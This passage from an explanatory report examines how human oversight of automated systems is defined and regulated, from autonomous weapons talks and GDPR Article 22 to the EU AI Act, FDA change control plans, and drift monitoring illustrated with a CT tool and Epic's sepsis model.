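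In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. Under one, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and states should consider this "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system". Another, which the experts added that year, allows for people to interact with a weapon "at various stages of the life cycle". The principles do not specify whether thorough work at one stage can make up for a missing decision at another, and this became the main point of disagreement.

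### Tracking, tracing and a grid of controls

Philosophers had meanwhile tried to define human control over systems that no person directly operates. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapting them from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions.

Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose the drone's commander would hold fire if an ambulance stopped beside the radar. The drone satisfies the condition in that situation only if it detects the ambulance and holds fire too. If it attacks because its software processes only radar signals, it isn't tracking the commander's reasons, even if it works as its engineers intended.

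The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition fails if the engineers understand the drone but assume the crew are responsible, while the crew accept responsibility without understanding the drone.

On this account, having a person approve each attack is neither necessary nor enough for meaningful human control. Control also depends on the weapon's designers. The theory is harder to use as a rule because it doesn't specify how reliably a weapon must track people's reasons, or whose reasons count when a commander and a lawyer disagree. Even after testing the drone on a thousand staged ambulances, a team might not know how it would respond to a school bus.

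Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum (2021) turned the idea into something closer to a checklist in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They set out a grid of three periods by three layers of control. The technical layer is the machine, the socio-technical layer is the machine and its operators, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise both. The entries here are illustrations for the radar-hunting drone.

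| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Engineers test the software against decoys | The software ends the search when the set time runs out | Analysts examine the drone's records |
| Socio-technical | Crews train, and a commander chooses the area | An operator watches and can call the drone back | The unit reviews the attack and changes its procedures |
| Governance | Officials approve development and fielding | Political or military leaders can suspend the drone's use | Courts or parliament call commanders to account |

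Verdiesen and her co-authors argue that controls at all three layers can together amount to comprehensive human oversight. The grid helps to find gaps. If an army has excellent tests but nobody outside the unit ever examines an attack, the bottom right cell is empty. A full grid is weaker evidence of oversight, because controls can exist without working.

### Can decisions before launch be enough?

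In papers for the expert group in 2018 and 2019, the United States, Britain and Australia all said that armed forces exercise control throughout a weapon's development and use. The United States argued that people can exercise judgement over force by deciding how, where, when and why to use a weapon, without having to control it manually. On this view, a well-tested weapon with sensible limits may need no further human decision after launch.

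Missile defence is the strongest case for this view. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop several incoming missiles, and having to approve each shot could get them killed. Bainbridge likewise wanted automatic responses to industrial failures that unfold within seconds. Supporters also argue that precise guidance can carry out a commander's intention better than a person aiming under fire. The poor record of hurried reviewers in medicine also lends the view some support, because it suggests that an approval step wouldn't necessarily prevent many mistakes.

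The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the laws of war, accepts that human control can begin during development but argues that it must continue afterwards. It says the laws of war place duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out a particular attack, including duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the attack's military advantage. An engineer cannot make these judgements years in advance, because the value of destroying a radar may change within an hour if the front line moves, and so may the number of civilians nearby.

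Defenders of upstream control can fairly reply that a gunner can't call back a shell either, though a shell lands within a minute or so and a drone might search for hours. The longer and wider the search, the less the commander knows at launch about what the drone will attack. This is why the ICRC has called since 2021 for legal limits on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the types of target. The US directive also requires a weapon to stay within a time and area, but these need only match what commanders and operators intend. Both sides therefore accept this kind of limit but disagree about who should set it and whether it should bind every country.

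They are further apart on weapons that target people. The ICRC wants to prohibit these altogether, and so do many campaigners, who consider it degrading for a machine to decide that a person should die. Better testing cannot remove that objection, because it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

When the treaty's members reached an agreement on 21 November 2026, conference chair Julien Thöni said that the 128 participating states would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The Associated Press story in ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), is more sceptical. It reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and describes this mainly as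 two more years of discussion. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the states committed to working on a text but not to adopting a treaty.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the agreement and can still block the text in 2028.

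The states left open whether the eventual rules will be legally binding. Drafters also have no common standard of human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the existing wordings. The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NATO refers to appropriate judgement and care. Britain has adopted the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", but achieves it through "context-appropriate human involvement", which could take place largely before launch. If the drafters choose wording this flexible, a country could count its design reviews and tests as most of the human control it must exercise. If they require a person to judge each attack, some weapons that passed those reviews would become unlawful to use without a further human decision.

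## How did the law move from reviewing a decision to duties across the lifecycle?

Civilian law also started with the moment of decision, more than thirty years before campaigners asked who should authorise a robot's strike. France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from relying at all on automated profiles of people when judging someone's behaviour. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for their decision. A bank, for example, could use one if its decision also rested on something else, such as an employee's opinion.

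The European Union followed the looser rule. Its 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them if those decisions rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. In 1992, while drafting the directive, the European Commission, the EU's executive, warned that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and give up responsibility. That is a fair description of automation bias, but the word "solely" excluded decisions in which a person simply deferred to the machine.

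The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive in 2018, kept the word "solely". Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

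### A reason to add a signature

If a lender's software rejects loan applications automatically, the lender needs one of the three justifications and must give applicants meaningful information about the logic involved. If an employee approves each rejection first, Article 22 may not apply, so the easiest way for the lender to avoid the rule is to have an employee approve rejections quickly.

Data protection authorities tried to close this gap in joint guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They warned that an organisation could not avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision, and had to consider all the relevant data. In 2025 Britain added a similar test to its version of the GDPR, under which a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. The amending law also allowed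 more automated decisions than before.

These tests are hard to apply from outside. If an employee agrees with the software in 98 cases out of 100, either the employee may be careless or the software may be good. As with the Durham police's HART tool, an investigator would have to look at the cases the software got wrong to tell which. Even a conscientious reviewer could do little about a flaw in how the software calculated its scores.

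### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice focused on a credit score itself rather than on the person reviewing it. The score came from SCHUFA, a German company that predicts for lenders whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

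If the Court had accepted this, OQ might have had nobody to ask, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, said it had made no decision. To avoid this gap, the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

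A scoring company can therefore make the legally relevant decision before any loan officer opens the file. But the Court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so if a lender actually weighs other evidence, its supplier may still fall outside Article 22. The article also does not list tests that a scoring formula must pass before use. OQ could challenge her score only after being refused the loan, much as students could challenge their grades only after Ofqual's algorithm had marked them down.

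### Design enters the definition of oversight

Official guidance had widened the idea of oversight by then. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which described three approaches to oversight. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Term | What a person must be able to do | With the CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Intervene in every decision cycle | A clinician can correct the tool's result on each scan |
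| Human on the loop | Intervene during the design cycle and monitor the running system | Radiologists help to define a bleed, and a safety officer watches for drift |
| Human in command | Oversee the system's overall activity and wider effects, and decide when and how to use it | Managers decide whether to use the tool at night, or at all |

The experts' "human on the loop" is unusual because it includes the design cycle, so someone who helps to design a system could count towards its oversight without ever seeing it in use. Their "human in the loop" is also looser than usual, because the person must be able to intervene in each cycle but doesn't have to approve anything. The experts still thought that this ability to intervene was "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases.

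The guidelines treated testing differently from design. They held that the less people can oversee a system, the more extensive its testing and the stricter its governance must be. On this view, testing makes up for missing oversight and is not itself a form of it. The guidelines therefore brought design and monitoring under oversight, but not the whole lifecycle.

The Commission kept some of this breadth in a white paper of February 2020. Its examples of oversight included having a person validate an output before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or monitor a system with the ability to switch it off. They also included limits set at the design stage, such as requiring a driverless car to stop when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable. The law the Commission proposed in April 2021 was narrower and tied human oversight to the period when a system is in use.

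### The AI Act and the CT tool

That proposal became the *EU AI Act* (2024), which resembles product safety law more than data protection law. It sets conditions that a system must meet before anyone sells or uses it, so its protection doesn't depend on someone first being refused a loan. Most of the conditions apply to high-risk systems, meaning those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit, and those in certain regulated products. The CT tool would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Its developer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the radar-hunting drone falls outside it.

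| Stage | What the developer must do | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | Identify foreseeable risks, including from misuse, and reduce them through design (Article 9); make the tool possible to oversee (Article 14) | |
| Data preparation | Manage how it collects and labels data, and look for bias and gaps (Article 10) | |
| Training | Follow written procedures for quality control during development (Article 17) | |
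| Testing | Test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | |
| Deployment | Supply instructions that include the oversight measures (Article 13) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance (Article 72); report serious incidents (Article 73) | Monitor the tool, inform the developer, and suspend use if the tool may present a risk (Article 26) |
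| Retirement | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a tool that does not meet the requirements (Article 20) | |

Article 9 connects these stages by requiring a risk management process that runs through the whole lifecycle and uses the findings from monitoring. The developer must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give the hospital information and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", a term the article doesn't define. Like the Pentagon officials who set acceptable levels of unintended attacks, the developer must make a judgement that affects every later use.

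Article 10 covers choices like Chilamkurthy and colleagues' decision to count old bleeds as positive. A developer must examine its labelling and state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The data must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". That standard is realistic for scans on which senior radiologists disagree, but it leaves unclear how hard a developer has to try.

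For the clinician, the most important part is the EU AI Act's *Article 14*. The developer must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively during use. It must enable them to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the tool, or disregard or reverse its output
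- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Most of these give the overseer knowledge or the means to intervene, two of the four conditions that Faas and colleagues adopted for effective oversight. None of them addresses motivation or time. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since a similar warning did not make professionals more sceptical in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

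The EU AI Act also does not generally require a human in the loop in the narrow sense. The clinician must be able to overrule the tool but need not approve each flag. Article 14 makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

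Article 26 of the AI Act makes the hospital responsible for choosing the overseers and leaves it free to organise its own staff and resources. A hospital could appoint a skilled radiologist with full authority to overrule the tool, but allow only 15 seconds for each scan. This may break the Act, depending on whether the "necessary support" the hospital must provide includes enough time.

The Act's rules on testing may offer more protection here. Under Article 9, tests must ensure that a system meets all the requirements in the same section of the law, including those in Article 14. Read literally, this means the developer must find out whether clinicians can really oversee the tool. The developer could give them scans on which the tool is wrong, as the Nottingham researchers did with mammograms. But the Act doesn't describe such a test, and a developer might argue that a clear manual and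 a stop button are enough.

After release, the developer must keep checking that the tool meets the requirements. Article 73 normally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, up to ten if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Medical devices are partly exempt, so if the CT tool missed a bleed and the patient died, the developer would report it under medical device rules. Article 73 would still apply if the incident breached laws that protect fundamental rights, for example because the tool discriminated against patients from one ethnic group.

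### Organisations and the people in them

These duties run from design to withdrawal, but the European Union's AI Act uses the term "human oversight" only for the period when a system is in use. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce risks, particularly those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. Designing a warning or a stop button for the overseer does not count as oversight under the Act. The Act's definition is closer to the usual meaning than the experts' 2019 definition is.

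The law has spread organisational responsibility across the lifecycle more clearly than it has spread human judgement. Articles 14 and 26 require natural persons to oversee the system, whereas Articles 9, 10, 17, 72 and 73 place duties on the provider, which is usually a company. The company must set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff, so somebody should be answerable for each task. But it could still use software to label scans, search for bias and analyse monitoring data.

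The provider also does much of the checking. An outside body would assess the CT tool because it is a medical device, but among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment. Providers of hiring or credit software assess their own compliance, though national authorities can investigate later. These checks are weaker than the Pentagon's two rounds of approval for autonomous weapons.

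Article 2(8) also limits the AI Act by excluding research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The duties on data and testing attach to the product, so they cover this earlier work once the system is sold or put into service. A developer that trains a CT tool on badly labelled scans and then abandons it has not broken Article 10, but if it sells the tool, it must be able to show how it prepared the data and what it tested.

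A developer that plans to sell a high-risk system therefore has to keep proper records from the start. But the high-risk rules generally don't let an authority intervene while a model is still in the laboratory. They would not cover an experiment like Google's training run with the misapplied penalty, because Google never released the model.

### Adding a person does not change the category

Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, reject that approach for the AI Act's listed uses. A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. Software that scores people's creditworthiness would therefore remain high-risk even if a loan officer reviewed every score, and that review would be one of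 the requirements for using it.

Human involvement can still help a provider show that its system is exempt. The provider may argue that the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or only improves work a person has already completed. Software that corrects the grammar of a loan officer's finished letter might qualify. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. The European Commission also says that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

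The draft also treats several components as a single system if together they influence a decision about someone, so a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

Because whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, a provider might describe that purpose too narrowly. The European Commission anticipates this, and would still treat a system as high-risk if the provider excluded hiring in its terms of service but promoted the system to recruiters. However, the provider makes the initial assessment, and an authority has to notice if it is wrong.

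The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing them, as the legal newsletter datalawgy (2026) pointed out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, and was still collecting comments in June.

### The postponement of 2026

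Few of these duties apply yet. The rules for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for regulated products, including the CT tool, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities needed to enforce the law.

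Articles 72 and 73 are in a chapter that the regulation did not postpone. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems now applies from the later dates. So in practice, the duties to monitor and report will probably start at the same time as the postponed duties.

Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a system is on the market before the rules for its category apply, the high-risk duties cover it only once its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in 2026 that this exemption includes later copies of the same type and model. For example, if the CT tool's developer makes its first sale in July 2028, a private hospital could buy an identical copy in 2031, and neither the hospital nor the developer would owe the new duties for it, although medical device rules would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must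 comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Developers therefore have a reason to release a system before the deadline and to avoid major changes afterwards. This works against Article 9, which requires them to act on what monitoring reveals. A developer that learned of a serious weakness might prefer a small repair to a redesign that would bring the whole system under the Act.

The regulation also changed some of the duties themselves:

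- Providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.
- Deployers may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Lawmakers recognised that bias can come from a deployer's actions as well as from the system, which fits the Joint Research Centre's advice to monitor people's overrides. Deployers don't have to look for such bias, though.
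- The Commission will publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of imposing a binding template.
- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection. It can then limit the duties in several articles, including Articles 9, 10 and 14, so the final list for medical devices may be shorter than the one above.

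Under Article 27, certain deployers will also have to assess how a high-risk system in a listed use could affect people's fundamental rights, and describe how they will carry out human oversight, before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template in November and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. The duty applies from 2 December 2027.

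This is fairly close to Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it. But deployers only have to notify an authority of the result. They don't need the authority's approval or experimental evidence that their reviewers catch errors.

### An unfinished standard for oversight

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't define the word, so technical standards may settle much of its meaning. According to the European Commission, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the system doesn't meet the requirement. If the standard requires little more than a warning and a stop button, it may be hard to demand more from a provider.

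The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is among the unfinished ones. In March 2026 it also covered transparency, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that by August it covered only human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, invited comments on that version until 7 October. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists logging and transparency as separate drafts.

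The split gives oversight its own document, but that document may not be written for the people who do most of the overseeing. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary from an EU-backed standards project, describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service. A developer can design a good warning screen for radiologists, but the hospital sets their shifts and the number of scans each of them must read.

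The draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), covers more of the lifecycle. It defines the lifecycle as running from inception through retirement, and would require systems to be able to record events throughout it. For some irreversible harms, an organisation would have to keep the logs until someone could identify the harm, which may be longer than the Act's usual minimum of six months. After a missed bleed, an investigator could use the logs to see what the tool had flagged, but would need a record of the clinician's own reading to work out whether the clinician had also missed it.

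### Rules outside the European Union

Other governments have also extended oversight across the lifecycle, mostly in less detail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, unlike the state laws that now bind developers of the most capable models. It groups the work under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, and recommends that organisations define who oversees a system, document how they do so, and test the system regularly. It also covers the end of the lifecycle more directly than the AI Act does, with procedures for switching systems off and phasing them out safely.

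The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure adequate transparency and oversight for activities "within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems". The treaty's explanatory report uses "oversight" broadly, to cover the ways people and institutions monitor, evaluate and guide those activities. That would include work at the design stage, which the AI Act's definition leaves out.

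The treaty leaves much of the detail to each country. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them, and lets governments choose how to address risks from other companies. Like the AI Act, it generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, but it covers tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, nearly two years before the first of the EU's postponed duties. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices. Companies must manage risks, protect users, explain results as far as technically possible, keep records and have people supervise the system. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must also identify and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle. The government announced that it would not impose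 fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is unlikely to deter a large developer.

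## Why does oversight continue after a system is released?

A tool that passed every test before release can still become less reliable because the hospital around it keeps changing. The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act address this risk. A clinician can judge whether the CT tool is right about one patient's scan, but cannot tell from that scan whether the tool has become less accurate since last year.

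Model drift can start with the equipment. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces smoother images than those the tool learned from, the tool may overlook faint bleeds. A software update to the old scanner can have the same effect and is harder to notice. The patients may also change, for example when a hospital opens a trauma centre. Or the developer may update the tool, improving its average performance while making it worse for one group of patients.

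### The same tool with different patients

A change in who is tested can make a tool less useful even if its software stays the same. Suppose the CT tool flags 90% of the scans that show a bleed (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other scans unflagged (its specificity). The share of its flags that are correct also depends on prevalence, the share of all scans that show a bleed:

share of true alarms = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

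At first, doctors order scans mainly for patients with severe symptoms, and 10% of scans show a bleed. Then the emergency department starts scanning most people with minor head injuries, and the share falls to 2%.

| Per 1,000 scans | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 20 |
| Bleeds the tool flags | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of true alarms | 50% | about 16% |

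About five in six flags are now wrong, and clinicians who keep checking them and finding nothing may start to dismiss them. Each false alarm looks the same as earlier ones, so only someone who counts them would notice the change. The calculation may also slightly overstate the tool's performance, because minor injuries may cause smaller bleeds that are harder to detect.

### How many cases it takes to see a decline

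Now suppose the patients stay the same but a scanner update lowers the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Among 10 bleeds, the tool would miss an average of 2 instead of 1. But a tool with 90% sensitivity would still miss two or more about 26% of the time, so two misses would not establish a decline. Among 200 bleeds, the average would rise from 20 misses to 40. A tool with 90% sensitivity would miss 40 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 such samples, so 40 misses would be clear evidence of a decline.

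A radiologist who sees ten bleeds a month could recognise every one the tool misses and still have no good reason to suspect the tool. To collect 200 bleeds, the hospital needs about 2,000 scans if 10% of them show a bleed, and about 10,000 if 2% do. Gaube and colleagues describe longer-term oversight as using data gathered over days or weeks, but a small hospital might need a year or more to collect 200 bleeds.

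### From a fixed product to planned changes

Developers also have to change a tool to keep it accurate. However, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A developer generally has to apply again before making a significant change. This process suits an artificial hip better than a model that its developer could retrain every few months. It also gives a developer that discovers drift a reason to delay fixing it, much as the AI Act's exemption for older systems does.

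In 2019 the FDA proposed letting developers of AI software describe future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. They are part of the FDA's "total product lifecycle" approach, which considers a device's design, maintenance and performance in use together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts.

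| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example for the CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the developer intends to make | Retrain the tool every year and adapt it to two more makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the developer will make and test each change, and the results it must achieve | Test on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and release the update only if sensitivity and specificity both reach 90% |
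| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the developer will limit the risks | Retraining could worsen results on older scanners, so test each make separately |

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a retrained CT tool later passes the tests in the protocol, the developer can release it without a new application. If it fails, the developer can keep the old version on the market. A change outside the plan, such as training the tool to also detect strokes, would probably need a new application. The FDA warned in its December 2024 guidance, which it reissued in August 2025, that it could seek to seize a device or obtain an injunction if the developer departed from the plan.

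The FDA also recommends telling users about each update, for example through a version history, and about the device's current performance. A hospital that sees a jump in misses in March could then check whether a new version arrived that month. Another rule makes it harder for small changes to add up unnoticed. Developers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version changed later under the plan.

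Under a plan, the FDA's reviewers assess the procedure for changing a tool in advance, and may never see the changes themselves. The agency will consider plans in which software updates the device automatically, although it suggests that developers set limits on such updates. Nobody then has to approve each update.

The guidance on change plans is final, though not binding. Broader guidance on managing AI devices across the lifecycle has been a draft since January 2025. It recommends how developers should describe their monitoring after release, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing this document as a second-tier priority. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has now made it a top priority for the 12 months from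 October 2026.

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, but it doesn't review all clinical software. Congress excluded some tools that give health professionals recommendations from the FDA's authority. One of several criteria for exclusion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. By contrast, the European Commission's draft guidelines reject the idea that adding a reviewer makes a system less than high-risk. The American rule relies heavily on the professional making each decision, who cannot see whether the software's performance is drifting over time.

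### What researchers found when they checked a sepsis model

A change plan is useful only if somebody notices that a tool needs changing. In one well-known case, the discovery came late. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

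In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. They found it substantially less accurate than Epic had claimed (MedCity News, 2021). It raised alerts on nearly a fifth of hospitalised patients but caught few cases that clinicians had missed. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which MedCity News misreported as 63% of patients classified correctly. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

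Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), the Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which Singh considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Clinicians could not see this labeling choice in an individual alert, just as they could not see Chilamkurthy and colleagues' decision to count old bleeds.

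Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new version did better than the original at all four, but the results varied widely. For comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

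| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of true alarms | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. Results differed even though all four systems had already adjusted the model to their own patients. MetroHealth had the highest AUC in the table, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's, partly because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

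These figures also leave out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and about 10% at Emory. A hospital that monitored only the valid scores would not learn how often patients developed sepsis before the model produced a usable score.

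How a hospital counts a model's scores can matter as much as how well the model works. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the second version of the sepsis model in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 using every score. The share of alarms that were true fell from 14.5% to 4%. The per-patient figures suit decisions about whom to put on a watchlist, while the per-score figures are probably closer to what a nurse responding to repeated alerts experiences.

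### How often hospitals check

The hospitals in these studies had research teams, but Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them on their own patients. They cite a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues, based on a 2023 survey, in which about 61% of the US hospitals with predictive models reported checking accuracy on their own data and 44% reported checking for bias. Hospitals could count a single check before launch, so regular monitoring is presumably less common.

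*From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) describes a shift in hospital oversight from individual review towards committees, boards that govern models, and systems for learning from incidents. The review relies heavily on laws and guidelines, so it is better evidence of what experts recommend than of what hospitals do. It also finds that measures of whether human oversight works are still immature.

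Old versions can stay in use long after a better one exists. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's second sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the replacement came out. Some may have had good reasons, such as satisfactory results of their own, but published evidence alone doesn't seem to lead to withdrawal.

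### Who acts on a warning

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as comparing a system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a preset performance threshold. For the CT tool, the clinical safety officer could count the misses in every 200 confirmed bleeds. An unchanged tool would average 20 misses, but chance alone would produce 29 or more in about 3% of samples and 33 or more in about 0.3%. The hospital might decide to investigate at 29 and restrict the tool at 33. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the count would reach 33 in about 90% of samples.

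Lower limits would catch a decline sooner but cause more false alarms about the tool. The hospital shouldn't wait for 200 bleeds if the evidence points to a specific fault. Three misses in a week, all from a newly installed scanner, would justify an immediate check.

What happens next depends on the cause and on who has the power to deal with it:

| Response | When it might fit | Who can carry it out |
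|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold or the workflow | Prevalence has fallen and false alarms are swamping staff | The hospital, if the tool's design and instructions allow it |
| Restrict | The misses come from one scanner or one group of patients | The hospital |
| Retrain | The images or patients have changed for good | The developer, under its change plan or after a new application |
| Withdraw | The harm is serious and nobody can fix the cause quickly | The hospital for its own use, or the developer for all its customers |

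The developer usually controls the model, so a hospital safety officer who discovers drift may be able to stop using the tool but not repair it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor communication between frontline operators and developers, which would at least make warnings less likely to get lost. After the 2021 study, Singh called for more open-source models that outsiders could easily test and that hospitals could turn off if the models proved useless.

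Turning a tool off becomes harder once staff rely on it. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both sepsis models without showing anyone the alerts, to get a cleaner comparison, but the hospitals depended on the models for patient care. A hospital that wants to be able to stop using a tool needs a way of working without it and staff who still know how to work that way, so Bainbridge's concern about fading skills applies here too.

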